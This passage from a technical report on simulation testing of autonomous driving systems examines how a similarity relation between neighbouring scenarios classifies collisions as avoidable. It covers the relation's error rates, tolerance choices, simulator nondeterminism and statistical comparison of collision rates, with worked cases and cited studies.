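The full framework found about 2.1 times as many failures as the scenario writer alone, averaged over the two environments. Sharing results made a large difference on the highway. In the roundabout, the version without sharing found slightly more failures. If each iteration tested one scenario, that version found 29 failures in 50 scenarios and the version with sharing found 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

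These counts measure how many failures the framework finds, but not how often the validator is right. The researchers also warn against treating the failures as realistic for a deployed system, because the simulator and driving rules are so simple.

CREAD's baseline runs resemble the follow-up runs in better light discussed earlier, although CREAD does not determine whether a collision was avoidable. If the baseline run has no collision and the disturbed run ends in one, a safe manoeuvre existed, as long as the surrounding cars react to it in the same way in both runs.

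### Missing labels, error rates and replications

Measuring how often the similarity relation misclassifies collisions would require a set of collisions independently labelled as avoidable or unavoidable. No study comparing the filter with such labels has been found, and neither have any error rates. The developers' confirmations are only a partial substitute because they cover failures that the testers chose to report, so they provide no information about the collisions that the filter dismissed.

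Small error rates matter a lot when real failures are rare. Suppose the filter classifies 37 of 1,000 collisions as real failures, in line with the first reading of Han and Zhou's figure. If it wrongly classifies 2% of unavoidable collisions as real failures, about 20 of those 37 are false alarms. If 2% of the 963 dismissed collisions were avoidable, the tester has also discarded about 19 real failures.

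The expert assessment by Yousefizadeh and colleagues comes closest to an independent check. It covered CARLA runs of InterFuser, a driving system that relies on neural networks. But the violations it examined came from other relations and did not have to involve a collision. Assessing only violations also cannot show how many unsafe runs a relation misses.

A formula could supply labels more cheaply than experts. *Teach-to-Crash* classifies a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds before impact, the ego vehicle had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance plus a 1.5-metre margin. The paper calls the resulting rate of avoidable collisions "weak evidence" that a scenario exposes a correctable weakness.

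The rule would need to change for Han and Zhou's kind of fuzzing. In Case A above, the crash happened less than a second after the obstacle appeared. The two-second window therefore includes time before the obstacle appeared, when the road was clear, so the rule would wrongly label this collision avoidable. A tester could fix this by starting the window when the obstacle appears.

Cases with a known answer would be more reliable. Cao and colleagues start from failures for which engineers already have evidence of the root cause. Their tool reruns each failure in varied scenarios and separates variants that end without a failure from those that reproduce the same fault or trigger a different one. It also sets aside variants that the simulator cannot run reliably. They aim to produce more tests for a known bug, but researchers could also use a collection of such failures to count how often the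 similarity relation dismisses a real failure.

Researchers could measure the opposite error with collisions designed to be unavoidable, such as the one in Case A. If the filter confirmed none of 150 independent collisions like these, they could be 95% confident that its error rate on similar collisions was below about 2%. The set would have to include obstacles just inside the stopping distance, where a small shift is most likely to change the outcome.

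No later study is known to have repeated Han and Zhou's 2020 experiment on a current system either, whether a newer version of Apollo or a system like InterFuser. Apollo had reached its ninth generation by the time of Zhang's thesis in 2025. Older experiments that used the SVL simulator have also become harder to repeat. Zhang notes that LG, its developer, ended support in 2021 and that SVL is not compatible with newer driving systems. A team repeating such an experiment today would probably have to replace both the simulator and the driving software, and could not immediately tell which replacement had changed the result.

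## What must be assumed about the driving system, and when is the verdict wrong?

No known study has measured the filter's error rates, so confidence in a verdict depends on the consistency assumption behind it. This assumption is that a sound driving system's safety outcome does not change when the scenario changes slightly, except near the avoidability boundary. The boundary separates scenarios where the system can avoid a collision from those where it cannot. The car in the worked cases travels at 15 m/s, reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², so its boundary is at an obstacle distance of 26.25 metres.

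### Three conditions for a correct verdict

The following breakdown is a reconstruction from the decision rule, which needs three conditions to give correct verdicts.

1. The change is small in every respect that matters to safety.
2. The avoidability boundary does not lie between the two scenarios.
3. A defect shows itself as inconsistency, meaning that a system which wrongly collides in the source run avoids the collision in at least one follow-up run.

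A follow-up run without a collision proves that the system could have avoided a collision in the follow-up scenario. To conclude the same about the original scenario, the tester must assume that both scenarios are on the same side of the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions. If the boundary lies between them, the tester reports an unavoidable collision as a real failure, which is a false confirmation.

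When all follow-up runs end in a collision, the tester concludes that A(s) = 0. If a defective system collides throughout a region of avoidable scenarios, the tester discards a real failure, which is a false dismissal.

Testers can easily overlook a change that matters. For example, moving an obstacle by half a metre may bring it out from behind a parked van, so that the car detects it a second earlier. The simulator can also add changes. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tested seven driving systems in CARLA while varying one measured factor at a time. In one series, a vending machine and two waste bins stood further into the road in each variant. At an intrusion of 0.99 metres, the machine tipped over as soon as the simulator placed it, before any car arrived. The paper excluded this variant from every score. Testers should check the recording of a follow-up run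 for unintended changes.

*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) defines a boundary state pair as two states, one from which a driving model succeeds and one from which it fails. A mismatch, in which two similar scenarios have opposite outcomes, forms such a pair, with one scenario on each side of the system's pass–fail boundary. In a perfectly sound system, this boundary coincides with the avoidability boundary, so every mismatch is a false confirmation. In a defective system, the two boundaries differ, and the tester confirms only the failures close to the system's pass–fail boundary.

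### Case C and Case D

Case C is the borderline example from the discussion of easier neighbours, with the obstacle at 26 metres. In Case D, the obstacle appears at 40 metres and the perception module never detects it. The tolerance δ is again 0.5 metres.

| Case | Run | Obstacle appears at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Follow-up | 25.5 m | Collision at 3.0 m/s |
| C | Source | 26 m | Collision at 1.7 m/s |
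| C | Follow-up | 26.5 m | Stops 0.25 m short |
| D | Follow-up | 39.5 m | Collision at 15 m/s |
| D | Source | 40 m | Collision at 15 m/s |
| D | Follow-up | 40.5 m | Collision at 15 m/s |

Case C leads to a false confirmation, because the avoidability boundary lies between 26 and 26.5 metres.

This happens with a sound system whenever the obstacle appears less than half a metre inside the stopping distance. If a fuzzer places obstacles evenly, these cases make up 0.5 / 26.25, or about 1.9%, of the system's collisions. A generator that searches for close calls produces more of these cases. If it places all obstacles between 20 and 30 metres, the share rises to 0.5 / 6.25, or 8%.

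In Case D, a working driving system would have stopped 13.75 metres short of the obstacle. The car hits it at full speed in all three runs, so the tester dismisses a real failure. The constant impact speed suggests that the car never braked, but the decision rule uses only the outcomes.

Such consistent failures also occur in experiments. In another series by Bulat and colleagues, a vending machine stood 0.49 to 0.68 metres into the lane, leaving a gap of at least 2.32 metres for a car 1.84 metres wide. Four of the seven driving systems each touched the machine in all 36 of their runs across 12 positions. Comparing neighbouring positions would therefore have led a tester to dismiss all 144 contacts. Another system, HiP-AD, passed cleanly in 20 of its 36 runs, so the gap was wide enough.

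Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in the driving system supplied with the LGSVL simulator. At junctions with traffic lights, it failed the safety requirements from all four starting states, however far away the other vehicles were.

A system that detects the obstacle but reacts late can also fail consistently. Suppose a defect lengthens every reaction time from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The car then needs 22.5 + 18.75 = 41.25 metres to stop, and it hits obstacles between 26.25 and 41.25 metres away that a sound system would avoid. The follow-up run avoids a collision only if the obstacle in the source run was within half a metre of the upper limit. The tester therefore confirms 0.5 / 15, or about 3.3%, of these real failures and dismisses the rest. A low rate of confirmed failures, such as the 3.7% that Han and Zhou recorded, does not rule out many more failures among the dismissed collisions.

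*AutoMT* (2025) measures both errors for other driving relations, such as the expectation that a car should slow down in snow. It presents a framework that uses language models to automate metamorphic testing, and compares the framework's verdicts with those of people in a user study. In 14.8% of all cases the test reported a violation that the participants did not see, and in 19% it missed one that they did. By the participants' standard, about a third of the reported violations were false alarms, and the test missed about 39% of the violations they saw. The participants also disagreed among themselves, with a kappa of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so some of the apparent errors may come from the human labels.

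### Why a sound system may change abruptly

Driving involves choosing between distinct manoeuvres. Li and colleagues distinguish a cautious policy, in which the ego vehicle waits for an approaching car, from a progress policy, in which it goes first. Suppose the ego vehicle needs 3 seconds to clear a junction, during which a car approaching at 15 m/s covers 45 metres. A sound system waits if the car is 44 metres away and goes if it is 46 metres away.

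The two runs look completely different, but they satisfy the similarity relation because neither ends in a collision. This is a good reason to compare safety outcomes rather than movements. The same problem arises when testing perception software. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) notes that requiring equal detection results is too strict, because slight drift causes many false positives.

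Many systems also fail when switching between manoeuvres. According to *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), problems arise mainly in the transition from safe caution to safe progress. Li and colleagues tested eight driving systems in four types of scenario, and each system had unsafe transitions in at least two types. Transfuser had the highest rate, with unsafe transitions in 71.5% of test cases at junctions with yield signs.

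The similarity relation catches only some of these failures. Suppose the system in the junction example wrongly predicts that it will clear the junction in 2.8 seconds. It then goes whenever the other car is at least 42 metres away, and collides if the distance is between 42 and 45 metres. The tester repeats each run with the other car half a metre nearer and half a metre farther. This confirms the collisions at 42 to 42.5 metres, because the system waits in the nearer run, and those at 44.5 to 45 metres, because it has enough time in the farther run. Together these make up a third of the range. At 43.5 metres, both follow-up runs also end in a collision, so the tester dismisses that collision as a false alarm.

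Detection thresholds also cause abrupt changes. A detector has to ignore faint signals, or the car would brake for shadows. An obstacle's signal may be just above the threshold in one run and just below it in the next, so the car reacts slightly later. At 15 m/s, a delay of 0.1 seconds adds 1.5 metres to the stopping distance.

If the specification permits reaction times from 0.5 to 0.6 seconds, the car may need from 26.25 to 27.75 metres to stop. It could hit an obstacle at 27 metres after a slow reaction and stop for one at 26.5 metres after a fast one. The collision would be physically avoidable, but the system would meet its specification in both runs. Whether this counts as a real failure depends on whether the specification is acceptable.

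Small differences can also grow when other road users react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle brakes a moment later, a driver in the next lane may pull ahead and block its only way out. Two runs with nearly identical starting states then present the ego vehicle with different problems within a few seconds. A tester can limit this effect by replaying the other vehicles' recorded actions, as *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) does when searching for failures from new starting conditions. However, the replayed vehicles cannot respond to what the ego vehicle does differently.

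Some abrupt changes have no such justification. Li and colleagues describe a case in which the driving system LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When they added a second car behind it, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass. The second car should not have affected whether it was safe to merge ahead of the first. Both runs were safe, but they show how sensitive a driving system can be to details irrelevant to the task.

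### Choosing the tolerance, the parameter and the neighbours

A larger tolerance reduces false dismissals and increases false confirmations. The table compares the sound system with the one that reacts a second late, assuming that the fuzzer places obstacles evenly and the tester shifts the obstacle by exactly δ in each direction.

| Tolerance δ | Sound system: unavoidable collisions wrongly confirmed | Slow system: real failures correctly confirmed |
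|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| 2 m | 7.6% | 13.3% |
| 5 m | 19.0% | 33.3% |

Even with a shift of 5 metres, the tester dismisses two thirds of the slow system's real failures. Adjusting δ alone cannot solve the problem, because both percentages grow in proportion to it.

A pilot test can help set the value. Yousefizadeh and colleagues point out that a wrong threshold in a relation can hide a true violation or create a false one, and they adjusted their thresholds after a pilot experiment. For the similarity relation, the pilot could use obstacles just inside and just outside a known stopping distance.

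The right tolerance also depends on which parameter the tester changes. Lowering the speed by 0.2 m/s shortens the stopping distance by about 0.6 metres at 15 m/s and about 1.1 metres at 30 m/s. A fixed tolerance for speed is therefore less strict at high speed, so it makes more sense to choose the change in speed by its effect on the stopping distance.

Several small changes can add up. Moving the obstacle 0.5 metres further away and lowering the speed by 0.2 m/s together give the car about 1.1 metres of extra room. The share of the sound system's collisions that the tester wrongly confirms then rises from 1.9% to about 4.2%. A distance measure based only on the largest single change does not account for this combined effect.

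Yousefizadeh and colleagues do combine the changes into one measure. It divides each numerical difference by the parameter's full range, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. They designed it to keep their generated tests varied. It is less suitable for judging avoidability, because the range of speeds a simulator allows is unrelated to how far a car travels while braking.

As in the earlier red-light example, a clear run means little unless the ego vehicle had to react. For two cars that approach a merge point at constant speed, Li and colleagues give a condition that the tester can check. Let xₑ and xₐ be the distances of the ego vehicle and the other car from that point, vₑ and vₐ their speeds, and d the length of the critical zone on each side of it. The cars can collide only if

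|xₑ/vₑ − xₐ/vₐ| ≤ d/vₑ + d/vₐ.

If the speeds are equal and d is 5 metres, the two distances must differ by no more than 10 metres for the cars to collide. Changing the difference from 9.8 to 10.2 metres removes the collision even if the ego vehicle ignores the other car. The tester can use the inequality to exclude such runs in advance.

The number of neighbours involves a similar trade-off. Each additional run gives a defective system another chance to avoid the collision, which reduces false dismissals. But one clear run is enough to confirm a failure, so each run in a new easier direction also adds a chance of crossing the avoidability boundary and confirming a false alarm. Requiring several clear runs makes false confirmations less likely but false dismissals more likely.

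Simulation time also limits the number of runs. With one step up and one step down for each of n parameters, changing them one at a time takes 2n runs, while trying every combination takes 3ⁿ − 1. That is 6 or 26 runs for three parameters, and 20 or 59,048 for ten. At a minute per run, the largest set would take about 41 days. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) identifies this exponential growth as the main difficulty in estimating a boundary between safe and critical scenarios.

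A few extra runs around a clear follow-up run may be more useful than a complete grid. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) distinguishes marginally safe tests, which lie close to failures, from robustly safe ones, which have safe neighbours. The paper makes this distinction when selecting seven tests for a real track, where slight imprecision could turn a marginal success into a failure. In Case C, the clear run at 26.5 metres is marginal, since every distance below 26.25 metres leads to a collision. A tester who sees this pattern should suspect that the avoidability boundary is nearby, although a slow system's own boundary would produce the same pattern.

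### Testing the remedies

The table shows four remedies applied to Case C, Case D and the slow system. The first three change which follow-up runs the tester uses, and the fourth applies a separate test to collisions that the tester would dismiss under the similarity relation.

| Procedure | Case C: unavoidable, 26 m | Case D: undetected, 40 m | Slow system: obstacle at 35 m | Error reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
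| Original rule | Wrongly confirmed | Wrongly dismissed | Wrongly dismissed | None |
| Harder neighbours only | Correctly dismissed | Wrongly dismissed | Wrongly dismissed | False confirmations |
| Several directions | Wrongly confirmed | Confirmed if a change makes the obstacle detectable | Usually still dismissed | False dismissals |
| Larger change if all collide | Wrongly confirmed | Still collides at 100 m, which suggests a defect | Clear from 41.25 m, but needs a reference value | False dismissals |
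| Second oracle for dismissed collisions | Wrongly confirmed before it applies | Correctly confirmed | Correctly confirmed | False dismissals |

One remedy is to run only neighbours that are strictly harder than the source test. As shown earlier, a run without a collision in a strictly harder scenario proves that the original collision was avoidable, so this remedy removes false confirmations caused by the avoidability boundary. In Case C, the tester runs only the test at 25.5 metres, which ends in a collision, and correctly dismisses the source collision.

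Requiring a pass on the harder test leaves many real failures unconfirmed, because many defective systems never pass it. Li and colleagues call a driving system rational if passing a critical test implies passing less critical ones. A fully rational system that avoids a collision in a harder run also avoids one in the source run, so the tester would confirm none of its failures, however slowly it reacted.

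Existing systems are not fully rational, so the remedy still finds some failures. In the same experiments, Apollo failed easier cases after passing harder ones in 3.9% of lane-change tests. For the four AI-based systems, the rate was between 1.7% and 7.3% in the scenario types where the problem appeared. Bulat and colleagues observed a related inconsistency in TFv6, a learned driving system. On the road with the vending machine and bins, it did not proceed in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing stood in its lane. It passed cleanly in every run only when the objects intruded furthest. Although the failures to proceed were not collisions, they show that a harder scenario can have a better outcome than an easier one.

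Changing only the distance leaves the obstacle in Case D undetected. The tester could instead replace the obstacle with another object that fills the same space. If the car then stops, the same braking would also have prevented the original collision. It would still be unclear whether any reasonable sensor could have detected the original object.

The type of object can strongly affect whether a driving system passes it. Bulat and colleagues placed 14 objects half a metre into the lane, leaving about 8 metres of road free. TFv6 passed 12 of them cleanly in all 36 runs, but did not pass a vending machine or a plastic chair in two out of three runs each.

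Rotating the whole scene is another useful change because it keeps relative distances and speeds the same. Li and colleagues report that driving systems can pass a test and fail the rotated version. If the road and visibility also stay the same, the avoidability boundary cannot lie between the two scenarios. A rotated run without a collision then proves that the original collision was avoidable, even if δ is not small.

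If all neighbouring scenarios also end in a collision, as in Case D, the tester could try a larger change, such as moving the obstacle to 100 metres. A car travelling at 15 m/s takes 6.7 seconds to cover that distance, so a collision there points to a defect even without an exact stopping-distance formula. It doesn't prove that the collision at 40 metres had the same cause, but it gives the engineer a reason to investigate.

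With the slow system, the larger change produces a clear run. By repeatedly halving the interval between 35 and 100 metres, the tester can locate the distance at which the outcome switches, 41.25 metres, to within about half a metre in seven more runs. This is the distance the car needs to stop. To judge whether it is acceptable, the engineer has to compare it with the 26.25 metres expected of a sound system. Treating the distant clear run as a confirmation would bring back the false confirmations that a small tolerance prevents.

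In the vending-machine tests, two of the systems that always touched the machine in the narrow gap passed it without touching it in all three runs on the road with 8 metres free. Those runs show that the systems could get past the machine when they had enough room, but not that the narrow gap was passable.

**A second oracle for consistent failures.** Humeniuk and colleagues judge a single collision by whether another vehicle left the ego vehicle a safe distance when it began to cut in or brake. With the deceleration rates written as positive numbers, the distance for two cars in the same lane is

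d = v_f τ + v_f² / (2a_f) − v_l² / (2a_l) + d_min,

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars, a_f and a_l their maximum deceleration rates, τ the reaction time and d_min a minimum gap. They use 5 m/s² for both cars, 0.2 seconds and 5 metres.

For a stationary obstacle and a car at 15 m/s, the formula gives 3 + 22.5 + 5 = 30.5 metres. If distance is measured from the moment the obstacle appears, the formula classifies both Case D and the slow system's collision at 35 metres as real failures. It would dismiss Case C, so combining it with harder neighbours gives the right verdict in all three examples. The formula's margin still excludes collisions between 26.25 and 30.5 metres, which a sound system could avoid. The tester also has to assume a reaction time and braking rate, which the similarity relation was meant to avoid.

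Using another driving system as the second oracle carries a different risk, because that system may have the same defect. One of the four systems that always touched the vending machine was a rule-based expert whose driving was used to train two of the others. Bulat and colleagues measured the gap instead of relying on the expert, and they point out that a check based on its success would have labelled every position as blocked.

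## How many runs does a verdict need when identical tests can end differently?

The decision rule assumes that a scenario ends the same way every time it is run. In many simulators it doesn't, and if a collision can disappear when the scenario is rerun unchanged, a collision-free follow-up run doesn't show that the small change prevented the collision.

### Where the variation comes from

Some randomness is deliberate. A simulated lidar may drop faint points at random, for example, and testers can repeat the same random choices by fixing the seed that generates them. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, distinguish this from unintentional nondeterminism, which is much harder to control. They name several likely causes. A simulator runs many tasks in parallel, and their order can change from run to run. Rounding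 errors can grow as vehicles interact. Some programs schedule tasks by the real clock, so the computer's speed affects the result. Game engines also tend to be built for fast graphics rather than exact repetition.

Much of the variation arises while the simulator is setting up the scene. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios that Osikowicz and colleagues examined, repeated runs differed within the first three sensor observations. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this can happen. Pedestrians in CARLA move randomly even when the seed is fixed. If one walks onto the spot where the simulator is about to place another, the second pedestrian never appears. CARLA does not record how many it placed, so a tester may unknowingly compare two runs with different numbers of pedestrians.

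The driving software also causes results to vary. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *DeFT* that the planning modules of Apollo and Autoware, another open-source ADS, are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same planned path. In a live run, however, the software's modules work in parallel and exchange messages. The planner may receive the newest position message in one run and a slightly older one in the next, and so choose a different path.

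*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) likewise separates randomness in the algorithms from variability in the equipment that runs the test.

### How often outcomes change

Osikowicz and colleagues ran each of the 220 scenarios ten times with TransFuser++, a learned driving system. In 96 of them (43.6%), the number of violations changed between runs.

This count covers every kind of violation, including driving too slowly, so the share in which a collision appeared or disappeared is smaller, but collisions with other vehicles were among the most variable results. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, Osikowicz and colleagues found changes in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios, though they used a different driving system and different roads.

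The experiment by Huai and colleagues is closer to the filter's situation because it starts from collisions. Eight test generators produced 658 collisions with Apollo, and the researchers reran each scenario nine times unchanged. Each round of reruns reproduced between 85.7% and 90.9% of the collisions. Only 471 (71.6%) recurred in all nine rounds, and the other 187 were intermittent.

Tran, Riviere and colleagues ran Autoware three times in each scenario of *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*. A careful driver could have avoided a collision in every scenario by braking. In the scenarios below, an oncoming car makes a U-turn at 10 km/h across the ego vehicle's lane. The last column shows the shortest time left before impact in the collision-free runs, calculated as if both vehicles had kept their current velocities.

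| Ego speed | Distance when the U-turn starts | Collisions in three runs | Shortest time to collision in the clear runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 17 m | 0 | 0.51 to 0.91 s |
| 25 km/h | 21 m | 1 | 0.29 and 0.32 s |
| 30 km/h | 25 m | 3 | No clear run |
| 35 km/h | 30 m | 2 | 0.31 s |
| 40 km/h | 35 m | 3 | No clear run |

Three runs are too few to estimate a collision rate. One collision in three runs is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%, and two in three with a rate from about 9% to 99% (95% confidence intervals). The two mixed settings may therefore have the same true rate. Even three runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety, since a scenario with a 63% collision rate produces that result about one time in 20.

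### What a single comparison gets wrong

Suppose a scenario ends in a collision in 30% of runs. The tester happens to see one of these collisions, moves the obstacle by half a metre and reruns the test. Even if the move has no effect, the follow-up run ends without a collision 70% of the time. The decision rule then classifies the original collision as a real failure, and the tester attributes the different result to moving the obstacle, although an unchanged rerun would have produced it just as often.

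More follow-up runs make this worse, because one clear run is enough to confirm a failure. The table shows how often the rule confirms a collision when changing the scenario has no effect.

| True collision rate | One follow-up run | Two follow-up runs | Ten follow-up runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 65% |

In each round of reruns in the Apollo experiment, between 9% and 14% of the collisions did not recur. If those reruns were free of any collision, one follow-up run per collision would have confirmed 9% to 14% of them as real failures even if the change it made had no effect, and nine such runs would have confirmed 28%. Both shares exceed the 3.7% that Han and Zhou recorded for Apollo, so a confirmation rate is hard to interpret without the results of unchanged reruns. The comparison doesn't show that Han and Zhou's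 failures were spurious, since Apollo's developers confirmed those reported to them and the earlier set-up may have varied less.

### Repeating an alarm before reporting it

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how many alarms disappear when tests are repeated. Its tool, CoCoMagic, compares the original version of InterFuser with a retrained one in CARLA. It applies relations such as "the car should slow down when a pedestrian appears ahead" and searches for cases where one version breaks the relation more severely than the other. Each such case counts as an alarm, even if neither version collides.

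CoCoMagic first runs each test once. If the measured violation exceeds 0.2, it runs the test twice more and takes the median of the three values. In the main configuration, this removed 53 of 412 alarms (12.9%). Across all experiments, including those with the rival search methods, it removed 219 of 1,581 (13.9%). Yousefizadeh and colleagues attribute most of the removed alarms to nondeterminism in the simulator. The tool repeats only tests whose first run exceeds the threshold, so these figures cannot show how many violations it missed because the first run measured too low.

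The same procedure is less effective for intermittent collisions. With only two possible outcomes, the median of three runs is whichever outcome occurred at least twice. The first run is always a collision, since that is why the tester repeated the test, so at least one collision in the two reruns is enough to keep the alarm. A scenario that collides in 30% of runs would therefore keep its alarm 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time. To estimate how often a collision occurs, the tester should count only the runs made after the alarm.

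### Comparing collision rates

Statistical metamorphic testing compares two sets of outcomes instead of two single outcomes. Foster and colleagues illustrate it with the requirement that the ego vehicle's model should not affect how often the vehicle crashes. The tester runs the driving system several times with each of two models and uses a hypothesis test to check whether one crashes significantly more often. For the similarity relation, the two sets come from the source and follow-up scenarios, and the relation then requires their collision rates to be nearly equal.

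Fisher's exact test suits such small samples. Suppose the source scenario collides in 9 of 10 new runs and the follow-up scenario in 2 of 10, which makes 11 collisions in 20 runs. If the change had no effect, any 11 of the 20 runs would be equally likely to be the ones with collisions. The probability that exactly k of them fall among the source runs is then

P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 11 − k) / C(20, 11),

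where C(n, k) here stands for the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are 167,960 ways to choose the 11 runs. Of these, 450 put nine collisions among the source runs and 10 put ten there. An equally lopsided split in the other direction accounts for another 460. The two-sided p-value is 920 / 167,960, or about 0.0055, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

Three runs of each scenario are too few to be conclusive, even if all three source runs end in a collision and no follow-up run does. There are 20 ways to distribute three collisions among the six runs, and two of them are this extreme, so the p-value is 0.10. A two-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least four runs of each scenario. With exactly four, every source run must end in a collision and no follow-up run can, which gives a p-value of 0.029.

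Smaller differences need many more runs. If the true rates are 90% and 20%, ten runs of each scenario give a significant result about 84% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the tester needs about 25 runs of each scenario if the rates are 90% and 50%, and about 100 if they are 50% and 30%. Foster and colleagues' CARLA scenarios took around 13 minutes on average, so even ten runs of each of the two scenarios would take more than four hours per collision. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) investigated whether machine learning could identify flaky tests from fewer reruns.

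The number of collisions examined also matters. A tester who applies a threshold of 0.05 to 1,000 collisions could get up to 50 significant results by chance, more than the 37 real failures in the earlier example. A stricter threshold reduces these chance results but requires more runs.

A significant difference shows that the change affected the collision rate, but not that the source collision was avoidable. In Case C, where the obstacle is just inside the stopping distance, ten runs of each scenario would give a highly significant difference and still lead to a false confirmation. Equal rates can lead to a false dismissal. If both scenarios end in a collision in 3 of 10 runs, the relation holds, but the system avoided the source collision in most runs, so it would be wrong to dismiss it as unavoidable.

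It therefore makes sense to start by rerunning the same test unchanged. If ten new runs all end in a collision, the tester can be 95% confident that the system avoids the collision at most about 26% of the time. The tester can then treat the outcome as fairly stable and move on to neighbouring scenarios. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking the simulator itself before the main experiment, using at least 30 scenarios with 10 runs of each. At five minutes per run, that minimum takes 25 hours.

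### Is an intermittent collision a real failure?

If the other road users behave as they did in the failed run, a clear rerun of the same scenario can be better evidence that the failure was avoidable than a clear run of a neighbouring scenario. The rerun changes no parameters, so the avoidability boundary cannot lie between it and the failed run.

One of the Apollo scenarios meets this condition. The ego vehicle drives around a stationary car and approaches another car that is waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs, it stops well behind the waiting car. In the other four, it pulls up alongside, turns left from a lane meant for going straight, and hits that car. The system encounters the same waiting car in every run and usually handles it correctly, so the collision is a real failure even though it occurs in only a fifth of the runs.

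A CARLA scenario that Osikowicz and colleagues examined by hand does not meet the condition. In one run, a car on a motorway accelerates past the ego vehicle and cuts in, causing a severe collision. In another, the same car changes lanes while still behind the ego vehicle, and the impact is mild enough for the ego vehicle to finish its route. The milder run doesn't show that the system could have prevented the severe collision, because the other car moved differently. Before using a rerun without the failure as proof that the failure was avoidable, the tester should check in the recordings that the other vehicles followed the same paths.

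A collision that occurs in only some runs deserves as much attention as one that occurs in every run if the variation comes from message timing inside the driving software. The modules in a real car also run in parallel, so similar delays could occur on the road. An exception is when an overloaded test computer delays messages more than the car's own computer would.

DeFT, Huai and colleagues' tool, makes such failures repeatable. It records the messages between modules, reconstructs the input that the planner received at each step, and feeds it to the planner alone. It reproduced the faulty planned path in every rerun for all 658 collisions, including the 187 intermittent ones. This gives engineers a repeatable way to test a repair. However, DeFT classifies a path as faulty if it leads through the point where the collision happened. In Case A, a planner that braked as hard as possible would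 also produce such a path, so reproducing the path does not prove that a better one existed.

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* discarded flaky tests from its dataset, which is reasonable for training a predictor on clean labels. But a tester who discarded collisions that occur in only some runs would lose real failures such as the one at the red light.

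### What agreement between simulators adds

Repeating a test in one simulator cannot expose an error that the simulator makes every time. MultiSim, the tool from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, therefore searches for failures that occur in both of two simulators. The researchers tested three lane-keeping functions in BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. A test failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane, so the failures were lane departures rather than collisions.

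The MultiSim study reran each failure five times in the simulator that the search had not used, and counted it as valid only if all five runs failed. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures passed this check, compared with 65% for an older method that searches in two simulators separately and combines the results, and 47% for searches in a single simulator. The check was stricter for single-simulator failures, which had to recur in both of the remaining simulators. The rate also varied greatly with the choice of simulators. With BeamNG and Donkey, it was 99% for one lane-keeping function and only 25% for another.

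Requiring five failures out of five excludes many intermittent failures. A failure that occurs in 90% of runs meets this requirement only 59% of the time, and one that occurs in half of all runs meets it 3% of the time. The check is useful for finding failures that don't depend on one simulator, but fewer than five failures does not prove that the driving system is sound.

When a collision occurs in several simulators, it is less likely to be an artefact, but the agreement doesn't show whether the driving system could have done better. The collision in Case A would happen in any simulator with realistic brakes, so the tester would still have to compare neighbouring scenarios, ideally in each simulator. Moving a driving system between simulators can take substantial work. Osikowicz and colleagues could not run TransFuser++ in MetaDrive without major changes, because the two simulators use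 different sensor models and data formats.

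## Would another configuration or another path have avoided the collision?

The similarity relation changes the scenario and keeps the driving system the same. A tester can also rerun exactly the same scenario with a car that drives differently. If that car gets through without a collision, the original collision was avoidable. Because the scenario stays the same, as in an unchanged rerun, the tester doesn't have to choose how much it may differ and can't turn an unavoidable collision into an avoidable one, or the reverse, by altering it.

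Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, propose a definition of this kind. They call a collision avoidable if some other configuration of the ADS prevents it. In their case, a configuration is a set of weights in the path planner, the component that chooses where the car drives next. If C(s, w) is the outcome of scenario s with weights w, and w₀ are the original weights, a collision is avoidable when

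C(s, w₀) = 1 and C(s, w′) = 0 for at least one other set of weights w′.

### How the weights affect the car's path

Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019), in *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner*, describe an industrial planner that is probably the same one, since two of them also worked with Calò. At every time step, it lists short paths from the front of the car to a grid of points ahead, calculates a cost for each and picks the cheapest. Leaving out any terms without an adjustable weight, their description amounts to

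cost(p) = w₁ · a(p) + w₂ · L₂(p) + w₃ · L₃(p) + w₄ · L₄(p) + w₅ · L₅(p) + w₆ · L₆(p),

where a(p) is the greatest lateral acceleration along path p. Each L is 1 if the path exceeds a limit and 0 if it does not. The limits apply, in order, to lateral acceleration, speed, forward acceleration, braking and curvature.

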